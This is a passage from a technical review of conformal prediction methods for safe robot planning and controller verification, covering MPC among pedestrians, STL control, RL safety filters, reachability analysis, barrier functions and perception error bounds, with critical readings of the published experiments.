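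When the robot replans at every step, the safety proof needs only the one-step prediction regions. At time t the robot plans its whole remaining path but carries out only the first action, which takes it to x(t+1). The optimiser chose that state under the constraint with the one-step radius, C(t+1|t). At time t+1 the robot makes a new observation and replans, so every state it visits has met a constraint based on a prediction one step old. The guarantee for the mission follows if all T one-step regions contain the true values, which the calibration ensures with probability at least 1 − δ.

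The optimisation still includes the regions for later steps, though the safety proof does not use them. If one of them is wrong, the robot makes better predictions before it reaches that step. They are included because a robot that considered only the next step could walk into a gap between two people and then have no safe next step. A longer horizon makes this less likely but adds larger regions, which can force unnecessary detours.

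### What the proof assumes

The closed-loop proof has two main conditions. The first is that the optimisation problem has a solution at every step. The proof doesn't cover what the robot should do when there is none, and stopping is not always safe. It shows only that the probability that the optimiser succeeds at every step and the robot still violates the requirement is at most δ. If δ is 0.05 and the optimiser fails at some point in half of all missions, the violation rate among the other half could be as high as 10 per cent.

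The second condition is that the pedestrians do not react to the robot. It is needed because the calibration scenes show how people walk when this controller is absent or another one is driving. Lindemann and colleagues argue that the condition approximately holds for a car that drives conservatively. A later section covers what happens when it fails. Some planners use adaptive conformal prediction, which has a weaker, long-run guarantee. Examples appear in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) and *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026).

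The method also needs an exact model of the robot, because the robot must reach the planned state x(t+1). *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) removes this assumption. Its score measures the gap between the trajectory that a nominal model predicts and the one the robot follows, and the planner tightens its constraints by the calibrated bound on this gap. The guarantee applies to a new planning problem drawn from the same distribution as the calibration problems.

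Any such guarantee covers only the obstacles that the planner includes. In *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025), the controller ranks obstacles by collision risk. It uses an accurate but computationally heavy predictor for the risky ones and a lighter predictor for the others, and it leaves obstacles with negligible risk out of the constraints. This saves computation in a crowd, but the theorem doesn't cover an obstacle that is wrongly left out. The theorem also assumes, as before, that the optimiser finds a solution.

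### Tests in simulation

Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner in two simulators. In the first, a robot crossed a scene with three pedestrians generated by ORCA. The mission had T = 20 steps and δ was 0.05. They used 2,000 scenes for training, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. In 498 of the 500 test scenes, or 99.6 per cent, all regions computed at time 0 contained the pedestrians' actual positions. The target was 95 per cent, and coverage above the target is typical of the union bound.

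The experiment compared only an open-loop controller, which plans once, and a closed-loop controller, which replans. The cost function penalised high speeds and so also long routes. The average cost over the test scenes was 414 for the open-loop controller and 367.1 for the closed-loop one, a reduction of 11 per cent.

The second test used CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car at an intersection and four pedestrians. It used 1,000 scenes for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car replanned twice a second for 30 seconds, planning five seconds ahead each time. The open-loop problem had no solution. With replanning, the car violated the safety distance in 1 of the 100 runs. The one-step regions contained the pedestrians' actual positions 99.985 per cent of the time, against a required 99.83 per cent.

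This result is a weaker test of the theorem than it seems, because the controller in CARLA differed from the one in the proof in three ways. First, the mission had 60 steps, but the calibration divided δ by 30 because CARLA's real-time data collection limited the number of calibration scenes. The union bound over 60 steps therefore limits the failure probability to 10 per cent, not 5. Second, for each number of steps ahead, the controller used the smallest of the radii calibrated at different times, which can be too small at the other times. Third, because the planner's model of the car did not match CARLA's, the optimiser could violate the safety constraint and incur a penalty. This "slack" ensures that a solution always exists, but the proof requires the constraint to hold. One violation in 100 runs is still encouraging evidence about the modified controller, though the true rate could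 be close to 5 per cent.

### When the optimiser runs out of plans

A controller is recursively feasible if a solution at the first step guarantees a solution at every later step. The planner of Lindemann and colleagues lacks this property. Its regions usually shrink as the predicted time approaches, but a smaller region can still move onto a place the robot needs.

For example, a robot in a corridor might have to be at the 2.6-metre mark at step 20, at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian. At step 0, it predicts that the pedestrian will be at mark 0 at step 20, and the predicted region has a radius of 2.0 metres. The nearest position allowed for the robot is 0 + 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, so it can plan to reach the goal. At step 2, it predicts that the pedestrian will be at mark 1.5 at step 20, with a smaller radius of 1.2 metres. The nearest allowed position is now 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.2, which is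 beyond the goal, so the planner has no solution. Yet if the first region is correct, the goal is safe, because the pedestrian will be at mark 2.0 at most.

The remedy is to keep the old regions. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, let the planner satisfy whichever region is least restrictive among all those computed so far. For a planned state x(τ), the constraint at time t is

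max over s = 0, …, t of [c(x(τ), ŷ(τ|s)) − L·C(τ|s)] ≥ 0.

As time passes, the maximum includes more terms, so it never decreases. A state that was admissible at one step therefore stays admissible at the next. After the robot carries out the first action of its plan, the rest of that plan still satisfies every constraint. The robot can always follow it if the optimiser finds nothing better.

This argument requires a shrinking horizon, in which every plan runs to the end of the mission, so each plan is one step shorter than the last. With a fixed horizon, each new plan would extend one step past the end of the old plan, which has no action for that step.

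Because the planner may now rely on a prediction of any age, one-step regions are no longer enough, and the guarantee must hold simultaneously for every pair of a prediction time and a later time. For 20 steps there are 210 such pairs. At δ = 0.1, a union bound over them would need 2,099 calibration runs to give finite limits. Stamouli and colleagues avoid the union bound by taking the maximum over all pairs in the single normalised score described in the previous section, which needs only nine runs for a finite limit.

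Stamouli and colleagues compared their controller with the earlier one on three simulated pedestrians, using 2,000 training scenes, 610 calibration scenes and a coverage target of 90 per cent. Of 1,000 test scenes, 973 stayed within the new regions and 984 within the old ones, and they conclude that the new regions are tighter. But 97.3 per cent is surprisingly high, because a single score should cover between 90 and 90.2 per cent of scenes on average, and chance typically moves the figure by about 1.5 points in a test of this size. Perhaps the count included only some of the 210 regions, or the test scenes were easier than the calibration scenes.

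In the one test scene used to compare feasibility, the earlier controller classified the target as safe at time 0 but unsafe at time 2, and then had no plan. The new controller kept the target admissible and completed its plan. One scene does not show how often the earlier controller fails this way.

The theorem also assumes that the optimisation problem has a solution at time 0, when the plan must extend to the end of the mission. An open-loop controller has to solve the same problem, which had no solution in the CARLA experiment. Recursive feasibility therefore helps most on short missions, or with predictors that stay accurate for a long time. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) aims for both safety and feasibility with a different method. It uses a safety controller with a differentiable optimisation layer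 on top of calibrated obstacle detection.

### Requirements that link different times

Collision avoidance is a separate condition at each step, but many tasks can't be split up this way. For example, a delivery robot may have to meet a courier at some point between steps 5 and 10 and keep away from everyone else until then. Signal temporal logic can express this task, but the planner must choose when to meet the courier, and that choice determines which conditions apply at each step.

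Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, translate the whole requirement into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each simple condition, with margin μ(x, y), gets one such switch z at each time step. The switch obeys

min over y in the region of μ(x, y) ≥ ε − M(1 − z),

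where M is a very large number and ε a very small positive one. If z = 1, the margin must be positive even for the worst position in the region. If z = 0, the right-hand side is hugely negative and the constraint has no effect.

The logical operators become inequalities between switches. The switch for "always" can be on only if the switch for its condition is on at every step in the interval. "Eventually" needs the condition's switch to be on for at least one step, so for the courier the optimiser can choose from six switches, one for each of steps 5 to 10. A final constraint requires the switch for the complete requirement to be on. If a solution exists and every region contains the true value, the run meets the requirement. The program may have no solution even when the task is achievable, because the worst case over the regions can rule it out.

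A controller that uses the worst case over the region directly doesn't need a Lipschitz constant. In the earlier squared-distance example, the Lipschitz bound required 2.5 metres. The direct method again gives 0.8 metres, because the smallest value of ‖x − y‖² − 0.25 over a disc of radius 0.3 is zero when the robot is 0.8 metres from the centre. Yu and colleagues replace this minimisation with its optimality conditions so that it doesn't have to be solved separately inside the main problem, which works if μ is convex and differentiable in y. Another version of their program computes a lower bound on the robustness value, so that the planner can require a larger margin.

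Replanning is harder here than for collision avoidance, because past events still affect whether the task succeeds. Suppose the robot planned to meet the courier at step 10, and the courier walks out of the predicted region just before. The meeting fails, and no later action can repair it because the interval is over. Yu and colleagues adopt the idea of keeping old regions, but they can prove only that the program stays solvable with probability at least 1 − δ. Solvability and success both follow from the same event, that all regions hold, so they occur together with probability at least 1 − δ.

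Computation limits the approach because mixed-integer programs are NP-hard and the optimality conditions add nonconvex constraints. At step k, the closed-loop program has about k + 1 times as many of these constraints as the open-loop one, since it includes all earlier regions. Yu and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation on two tasks: regulating the temperature of a public hall next to two rooms that the controller cannot influence, and planning a robot's motion among other agents.

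### Filtering a learned policy

Many robots already have a policy that an engineer would like to keep. Reinforcement learning (RL) produces such policies by trial and error in simulation. They often make a robot move quickly and smoothly, but they don't guarantee that it will avoid collisions. A safety filter changes the policy's dangerous actions before the robot executes them.

Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, train a neural network as the filter. They simulate where the RL policy would take the robot over the next seven steps. The filter then learns to follow this path as closely as possible while staying at least the calibrated radius C plus a fixed safety margin away from each agent's predicted position.

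Unlike an MPC planner, the trained filter does not solve a constrained optimization problem during the mission. Training replaced the distance constraints with penalties, so the network may violate the constraints, and the guarantee holds only if the network satisfies them. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

In their simulations, the robot moved among two, four or six agents, with 20,000 training runs, 1,000 calibration runs and 1,000 test runs for each group size. They tried the filter on GA3C, an RL policy, and on ORCA, a cautious hand-designed rule that also underlies the crowd simulator mentioned earlier. The results for four agents were as follows.

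| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Average distance to other agents | Average time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA3C | 49 | 14 | 2.84 m | 7.50 s |
| GA3C with filter | 10 | 8 | 3.06 m | 8.28 s |
| ORCA | 3 | 27 | 3.20 m | 8.68 s |
| ORCA with filter | 2 | 15 | 3.13 m | 8.41 s |

The filter removed about 80 per cent of GA3C's collisions and made its trips take about 10 per cent longer. ORCA rarely collided even without the filter, so the benefit there was fewer timeouts. A second filter, trained with Gaussian uncertainty estimates instead of conformal ones, kept the robot an average of 3.86 metres from other agents, and the trip took 10.05 seconds. Its intervals contained the true positions in 100 per cent of cases, compared with 99 per cent for the conformal intervals, so it was more cautious than the task required.

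The 99 per cent figure matches the chosen δ of 0.01, but the stated procedure could not have produced it. Strawn and colleagues divide δ by the mission length, T = 80, so a finite radius requires at least 80/0.01 − 1 = 7,999 calibration runs. With 1,000 runs, the formula gives an infinite radius. Dividing δ by the seven predicted steps would require only 699 runs. If the experiments did this, the 99 per cent applies to each seven-step forecast, not to the whole mission. Either way, collisions did fall, but the drop comes from the trained filter and the theorem does not explain it.

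### Diffusion models as planners

Some planners generate the robot's whole path with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible trajectory by removing the noise in many small steps. Such a model can propose paths that look right but the robot cannot follow. The review *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024) describes PlanCP, which combines conformal prediction with a diffusion model of the dynamics to reduce uncertainty while maintaining performance. According to *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, such methods quantify the uncertainty of the generated trajectories and support offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded data alone.

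A diffusion planner of this type predicts the robot's own path, whereas the MPC planners above predict the paths of pedestrians. The robot's path depends entirely on its plan, but a pedestrian's path may be nearly independent of that plan. Calibration errors recorded with one planner may not represent the errors with another, so the engineer has to calibrate with the planner the robot will use.

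## How is a learned controller verified before deployment?

The planners in the previous section build a guarantee into the choice of each action. Many learned controllers have no such guarantee. Engineers train them to earn a reward or imitate an expert, and must then check whether they are safe. The controller is fixed by this point, so engineers can test it as many times as the simulator or test track allows.

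Engineers can verify a learned controller by scoring complete runs, computing which states the system can reach, or checking a learned function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. All three methods rely on random samples, so it matters whether the resulting safety claim covers every starting state or only a large share of them.

### Scoring complete runs

The simplest test, described in the opening section, is to score each recorded run by its negated robustness value and accept the controller if the limit C is below zero. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues applies this test to a single network's predictions and to a complete control loop. In the control loop, a neural network balances a pole on a simulated cart by pushing the cart left or right at every step. The pole must stay within 0.2 radians of upright, and the cart within 4.5 units of the origin, for 228 steps. Each run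 starts from a random state, with position, speed, angle and angular speed drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. For a target coverage of 0.95, the observed coverage over 500 repetitions was 0.950, 0.956 and 0.952 with calibration sets of 100, 300 and 500 runs, and the average limit was −0.113 each time. A limit of −0.113 means the pole stays within 0.087 radians of upright, or about 5 degrees, with probability at least 0.95. The experiment had no baseline and used no hardware.

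The engineer needs only recorded runs, not equations for the cart or the network, so the method can be used for controllers that act on camera images. But the claim applies to a random start from the box, not to every start. A controller that always drops the pole when it starts in one corner, making up 3 per cent of the box's volume, would usually pass.

The score must also match the requirement. If a run has to stay inside a set, the right score is its largest signed distance from the set over all time steps, with distances inside the set counted as negative. The survey's formula for this case uses the smallest distance instead, which is negative if the run is inside the set at even one step. An engineer who copied the formula could therefore accept a controller that leaves the set.

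A limit of zero or more does not show that the controller is unsafe. The engineer can test for that by reversing the sign of the score. If the resulting upper limit on the robustness value is below zero, the next run violates the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. A controller that fails in half of its runs will usually pass neither test.

### What acceptance means

δ limits the joint probability that the engineer accepts the controller and the next run is unsafe. Once the engineer has accepted the controller, the probability that the next run is unsafe can exceed δ.

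The probability that a controller passes the test and then fails can be much lower than the failure rate of a controller that has passed. Suppose a controller violates its requirement in 20 per cent of runs, and the engineer calibrates with K = 19 and δ = 0.05. C is then the worst of 19 scores, so the controller passes only if all 19 runs are safe, which has probability 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4 per cent. The probability that it passes and then violates the requirement in the next run is 0.2 × 1.4, or about 0.3 per cent, far below the 5 per cent that the theorem allows. But if it does pass and is deployed, it will still violate the requirement in 20 per cent of runs.

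An unreliable controller is more likely to pass by chance when a team tests many versions. If each of 100 versions fails in 20 per cent of runs and is tested on its own 19 runs, the probability that at least one passes is about 77 per cent. Retraining a controller on the failed runs and retesting it on the same runs is worse, because the calibration runs are no longer independent of the controller.

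A calibration-conditional guarantee addresses this problem. As the opening section showed, 59 calibration runs give 95 per cent confidence that the largest score covers at least 95 per cent of future runs. If all 59 runs are safe, the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the controller violates its requirement in at most 5 per cent of runs. To make the same claim for whichever of 100 versions passes, the team divides the 5 per cent risk of a misleading sample by 100, so each version needs 149 safe runs, provided all the versions were fixed before the runs were drawn.

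### Reachable sets from a simpler model

Run-level scoring tests one property at a time. Checking later whether a drone also avoids a newly built mast requires another test, with its own chance of error. A set that contains the whole run with probability 1 − δ can be used to check many such properties at once, because a run inside the set avoids anything that lies entirely outside it.

Standard methods compute a reachable set by applying the system's equations to a set of starting states. They fail when the engineer has only a simulator or when the equations are too complicated. Hashemi, Qin and colleagues proposed a method for these cases in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (2023). The engineer simulates runs from random starting states and trains a small neural network, the surrogate, to predict the whole run from its starting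 state. Existing tools can compute a set that contains the surrogate's outputs for every starting state. The engineer then uses conformal prediction on new runs to bound the surrogate's error, and enlarges the set by that bound in every direction.

Suppose a surrogate predicts the gap between two cars after ten steps, and its predictions over all starting states lie between 2.0 and 3.5 metres. If the calibrated error limit is 0.4 metres, the true gap lies between 1.6 and 3.9 metres with the chosen probability, so the requirement that the gap be at least 1 metre holds at that step with at least that probability.

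The 2023 method calibrated the error in each state variable at each time step separately and combined the results with a union bound. A drone with 12 state variables and 50 time steps has 600 such errors, so a finite bound at δ = 0.05 requires 11,999 runs (600/0.05 − 1). Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, avoid the union bound by calibrating only the largest weighted error, which requires 19 runs. Their method learns the weights while training the surrogate, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues find them by solving a separate optimisation problem.

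Hashemi and colleagues also train the surrogate to minimise a high quantile of the error instead of the mean squared error. Minimising the mean squared error can leave a few runs with very large errors, and those runs determine the conformal limit. The paper reports considerable improvements over earlier work on benchmark problems for cyber-physical systems. The method can also allow for a limited difference between the simulator and the real machine, which a later section covers.

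The error limit holds only for a run from a random starting state, so the enlarged set does not guarantee safety from every starting state, even though the surrogate's own reachable set covers all of them. If the surrogate is badly wrong in a small region of starting states, runs from that region can leave the enlarged set every time.

Later versions change the model or the shape of the error region. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) makes the reachable sets less conservative by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) fits a linear model by least squares and propagates the starting states and control inputs as zonotopes, symmetric shapes that remain zonotopes under any linear map. It bounds the model's error with a calibration-conditional guarantee, which applies to the calibration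 set the engineer drew.

Set propagation runs on the surrogate, so the size of the original network does not limit it directly, but networks with many outputs are still difficult. An image-segmentation network, for example, assigns a class to every pixel. For a 256-by-256 image, a union bound at δ = 0.05 would need about 1.3 million calibration images, even with only one error score per pixel. A single score for the whole image would again need only 19, but the surrogate would have to predict 65,536 outputs well enough for the enlarged set to be useful.

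### Training a policy for verification

A reachable set can also guide training. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to earn reward while keeping its calibrated reachable sets away from unsafe states. Its algorithm, ReCORS, learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and applies it repeatedly to predict a whole run under the policy. Sorting scores is awkward inside gradient-based training, so a second network estimates the error limits during training. ReCORS starts with a short horizon and lengthens it as the policy improves. The final guarantee uses a new calibration after training, so it does not depend on the second network.

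For that calibration, Ma and colleagues use 1,000 runs and a failure probability of δ = 0.1 for the whole run. They then draw N = 2,000 new starting states and compute a separate reachable set for each. A starting state passes if its set contains no unsafe state at any time step. If v is the share of states that pass, their theorem gives the lower bound

P(safe run) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/β)/(2N))) × (1 − δ) × (1 − β),

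where β = 0.05 allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. The square root is 0.030 here. Even if all 2,000 states pass, the bound is only 0.970 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.83, so no policy in these experiments could have a certified safety probability above 83 per cent.

The theorem also requires the error limits to hold with probability 1 − δ from every fixed starting state, but split conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. The failures could all occur among the states that passed. If half of all starting states pass (v = 0.5) and δ = 0.1, multiplying v by 1 − δ gives 0.45 before the other corrections, but the average guarantee supports only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.40. The difference is small when nearly all states pass.

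The experiments compared ReCORS with five other safe reinforcement learning algorithms in seven simulated settings across four domains: balancing a pole, following a lane, flying a drone and navigating among hazards. In the pole-balancing task, ReCORS kept a high safety bound for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the other algorithms had a useful bound beyond 20 steps. Two of them, RESPO and CRPO, did about as well as ReCORS on the drone tasks with linear constraints, but only because their drones learned to stay roughly where they were, which earned almost no reward. In some other settings, competing policies earned more reward than ReCORS but were much less safe.

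Ma and colleagues tried both the union bound and the single weighted score, and the resulting safety bounds were almost the same in most settings. They attribute this to the best weights being nearly uniform, and say that uniform weights correspond to the union bound. But the two methods set different error limits even with uniform weights. Over 50 steps, the union bound uses the 999th smallest of 1,000 errors at each step, while the single score uses the 811th smallest of 900, since 100 runs went into choosing the weights. The safety bounds were perhaps similar because both error limits were small compared with the distance to the unsafe states.

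Counting safe runs gives a much stronger result for a single fixed requirement. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, an engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the policy fails in at most 0.3 per cent of runs, without needing a learned model or a reachable set. The reachable sets in this work are mainly useful during training, when the algorithm uses them to measure how far each predicted run is from danger.

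### Neural reachable tubes

Engineers sometimes want to find all the safe states instead of checking one controller. Three cars moving at constant speed, for instance, may already be so close together that no steering can prevent a collision. Control theorists call the set of such states the backward reachable tube. From any state outside the tube, the right steering policy can prevent a collision.

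Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the tube from a value function V. For each state, V is the smallest margin to a collision along the future path when the cars steer as well as possible. Where V is positive, the cars can stay safe. The time and memory needed to compute V on a grid grow exponentially with the number of state variables, so the computation becomes impractical beyond about five variables. The three cars have nine, because each has two coordinates and a heading. DeepReach, a software tool, therefore trains a neural network to approximate V. The network also yields a steering policy, but an error in it can make an unsafe state look safe.

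Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, measure how often this happens. They take the set S of states that the network classifies as safe, draw N states from it at random, simulate the learned policy from each and count the k runs that end in a collision. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of S is at most ε, where ε solves

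Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β,

and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most k collisions if the true share were ε. Lin and Bansal reach the same bound through scenario optimisation, which a later section compares with conformal prediction.

An earlier method could certify a set only if none of its sampled states was unsafe. For the three cars, this restricted the certified safe volume to 0.56 (apparently as a share of the state space), with 99.999 per cent of that volume guaranteed safe. When Lin and Bansal allowed some unsafe samples, the certified volume rose to 0.81 and the guaranteed safe share fell only to 99.974 per cent. Both guarantees use β = 10⁻¹⁶. With millions of simulations, such a small β barely weakens the guarantee, and it lets the engineer try many candidate sets and keep the best one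 with little risk of being misled by chance.

They then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting errors that make a state look too safe a thousand times as heavily as errors in the other direction. The next table shows the volume they could certify as at least 99.99 per cent safe. The rocket must reach the landing zone, and in the harder version it must also avoid no-go zones on the way.

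| Simulated problem | State variables | Certified volume before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding collisions | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

These percentages are shares of states, and the remaining states can be unsafe. In one test, the three-car network classified 3,684,118 sampled states as safe, but 731 of them led to a collision. That is 0.02 per cent, but a machine does not visit the states in S uniformly. Many safety filters let another controller drive and take over only near the edge of the safe set. If all 731 unsafe states lay in the outermost 1 per cent of S, about 2 per cent of the states in that layer would be unsafe, a hundred times the average. The simulations also included no wind or other disturbances, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to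 future work.

### Neural barrier functions

A barrier function h is another kind of safety certificate. It is positive on the safe side and negative on the unsafe side, and at every safe state the controller must have an action u that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −a·h,

where a is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary, h is close to zero and may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A machine that starts on the safe side and always takes such an action therefore never leaves it. The engineer gets a guarantee for all time from a condition on single states.

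Neural networks can learn barrier functions from data, but checking the barrier condition at every state is hard. In *CPED-NCBFs*, MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) learn a barrier function from expert demonstrations and verify it with split conformal prediction. They argue that existing verifiers, such as logical solvers, mixed-integer programming and methods that propagate intervals through the network, often give loose, conservative bounds. They tested their method on a point mass and a unicycle model, a simple vehicle that drives forward and turns.

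Sampling works less well for barrier functions than for the other methods in this section, because the safety proof requires the barrier condition to hold at every state along the path. Suppose an engineer draws single states at random and finds that the condition holds at 99 per cent of them. If the 200 states in a 200-step run behaved like independent draws, the condition would hold throughout only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of runs. But consecutive states are close together, so the share could be much higher or much lower. If the failing 1 per cent formed a thin layer along the whole boundary, the condition would fail where it is needed to keep the machine on the safe side.

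A machine that fails the barrier function's condition at one state may still recover, so checking single states is a poor measure of how often accidents happen. Lin and Bansal instead simulate a complete run from each sampled state and count the sample as safe only if the whole run is safe. This gives a probability of safety for runs of a fixed length, but not the barrier function's guarantee for all time.

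### Probability coverage and geometric coverage

A set can contain 95 per cent of all runs and still leave out an important part of where the machine can go. Suppose a delivery robot turns left at a fork in 97 per cent of runs and right in 3 per cent. A region around the left branch alone can satisfy a 95 per cent guarantee. If there is a staircase on the right branch, an engineer who compares the region with a map will find no overlap with it. The guarantee is still correct, but the engineer would be wrong to treat the region as the full reachable set. That mistake becomes more dangerous if the robot later has more deliveries on the right.

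In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) ask how many runs it takes to find the full reachable set. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. If this distance is r, no reachable state lies more than r outside the estimate. In the fork example, the estimate misses 3 per cent of the probability, but its Hausdorff distance from the true set is roughly the distance between the branches.

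A probability guarantee implies a geometric one only if every neighbourhood of a reachable state has enough probability. Liu and colleagues give three conditions that ensure this. The set of starting states must have no thin spikes. The sampling density must be at least a fixed fraction ρ of the uniform density everywhere in that set. And the dynamics must have a Lipschitz constant L, so that two paths separate by a factor of at most e^(LT) in time T. A ball of radius r around any reachable state then has probability at least

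ρ · 2⁻ⁿ · e^(−nLT) · (r/R)ⁿ,

where n is the number of state variables and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states. For uniform sampling with n = 2, R = 1, r = 0.1 and LT = 1, this is 0.034 per cent. Coverage of 95 per cent is therefore far too weak to rule out a missed ball of that size, even in two dimensions.

The number of samples grows quickly with the dimension. A small ball of final states can come from a ball of starting states that is smaller by a factor of e^(LT), and the engineer needs a sample in every such ball. Liu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. With fewer than

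N = e^(nLT) · Rⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ · rⁿ) · ln(1/(2β))

independent samples, every estimation method has some system, among those that satisfy the conditions, for which it errs by more than r with probability above β. With β = 0.05 and the other values as before, this formula gives about 213 runs for two state variables, 7.3 million for six and 46 trillion for twelve. By comparison, 59 safe runs support a 95 per cent probability claim in any dimension.

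The lower bound concerns worst cases, so Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of dimension on a simulated robot arm with two, three or four links (four, six or eight state variables). They chose starting states either uniformly at random or with an adversarial method that searches for states likely to extend the known reachable set. They then fitted the rate at which the Hausdorff error fell as the number of samples grew. The table converts those rates into the factor by which the number of samples must grow to halve the error.

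| State variables | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 times | 7 times |
| 6 | 27 times | 13 times |
| 8 | 65 times | 23 times |

The proof of the lower bound covers only independent samples, so an adaptive search might avoid the growth with dimension. In every robot arm case, the adversarial search needed fewer additional samples to halve the error, but the number still rose with each added link.

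## How are errors in camera-based perception covered?

Most of the controllers in the previous section receive exact values for the machine's position and speed. A robot with a camera has to estimate these from images, and the estimates contain errors. The planner in the opening section's two-sensor example allowed for such errors but assumed that they had the same distribution everywhere. A camera's errors depend on what it sees, and therefore on where the controller has steered the robot.

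An error limit measured for a detector may no longer hold once a planner uses it, because the planner may choose routes that give the detector different views. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. For example, suppose an engineer measures a chair detector's errors while a robot drives through the middle of several rooms. When the planner uses the resulting limit, it keeps the robot farther from the chairs, so the robot sees them from other angles, where the errors may exceed the limit. This can happen even if the planner's code stays the same, because the planner now receives the calibrated detector's output instead of the original detector's output.

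An engineer can avoid the problem by keeping the controller fixed, calibrating on complete runs and making no claim about other controllers. Another option is to bound the error at every state the robot might visit, so that the bound holds on any route, but this takes more data or gives a wider bound.

### Calibrating on a grid of states

*Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid to bound the perception error at every state. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2020) had already combined dense sampling of the state space with smoothness assumptions. Yang and colleagues add conformal prediction, which lets them handle sensor noise with an unknown distribution.

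The engineer chooses a finite set of grid states so that every state in the workspace is within distance r of one of them. At each grid state x_j, the engineer collects many sensor readings, runs the perception network on them, and uses split conformal prediction to compute an upper bound E_j on the distance between the network's estimate and x_j.

For states between the grid points, the method relies on two Lipschitz constants: L_p for how the sensor's reading changes with the state, and L_q for how the network's estimate changes with the reading. Let x be the true state, x_j the nearest grid state, and x̂ and x̂_j the estimates at the two states under the same noise. Then

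‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − x̂_j‖ + ‖x̂_j − x_j‖ + ‖x_j − x‖ ≤ L_p L_q r + E_j + r,

where the second inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The robot does not know which grid state is nearest, so it uses the largest E_j:

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ max E_j + (L_p L_q + 1) r.

This limit applies at each state separately, whichever controller brought the robot there. But the grid grows quickly with the number of state variables. In the following table, each variable ranges from 0 to 1, r = 0.05, and the engineer takes 19 readings per grid state, the minimum for δ = 0.05.

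| State variables | Grid states | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 4,275 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 110,808 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 3 million |
| 6 | 244 million | 4.6 billion |

Halving r multiplies these numbers by about 2ⁿ for n state variables. r may have to be much smaller than 0.05, because the Lipschitz constants multiply it. If L_p L_q = 9, the grid adds 10r to the limit. Keeping this addition to 0.1 requires r = 0.01, or about 660,000 grid states for three variables.

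Real sensors do not always have a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, when a LiDAR's laser beam grazes a corner, a tiny movement of the sensor can make the measured distance jump from the near wall to a far one. The proof also requires the noise to have the same distribution at neighbouring states, although the paper's sensor model allows that distribution to vary with the state.

Yang and colleagues use the error limit in a controller with a barrier function. The controller enforces the barrier condition with enough margin to cover every state within a distance Δ of the estimate. It keeps each action only as long as the true state is sure to stay within Δ of the estimate, assuming the error limit holds, and then takes a new reading.

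In a test, the controller drove a simulated tenth-scale racing car down a corridor and around a corner. The car had a LiDAR sensor with 64 noisy beams, not a camera. With 12,500 calibration readings and a target coverage of 75 per cent, the error limit was 0.34. During driving, 75 per cent of the errors were below 0.32, so the limit held slightly more often than required. The car stayed safe in 93 per cent of 100 runs, each lasting 30 seconds, compared with 16 per cent for an ordinary barrier function that treats the estimate as exact.

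The theorem guarantees safety for m successive actions with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. Yang and colleagues set Δ to 0.35, only 0.01 above the error limit, so at its top speed of about 1.4 metres per second the car needs a new reading every 0.007 seconds, or about 4,200 per run. With δ = 0.25, the guaranteed probability of safety for such a run is practically zero. A 95 per cent guarantee would require a δ of about 0.000012, and so at least 83,000 readings at every grid state. The car did much better than the theorem guarantees, probably because one bad estimate rarely steers it into a wall before the next reading. Yang and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants by sampling, which can miss the places where the reading changes fastest.

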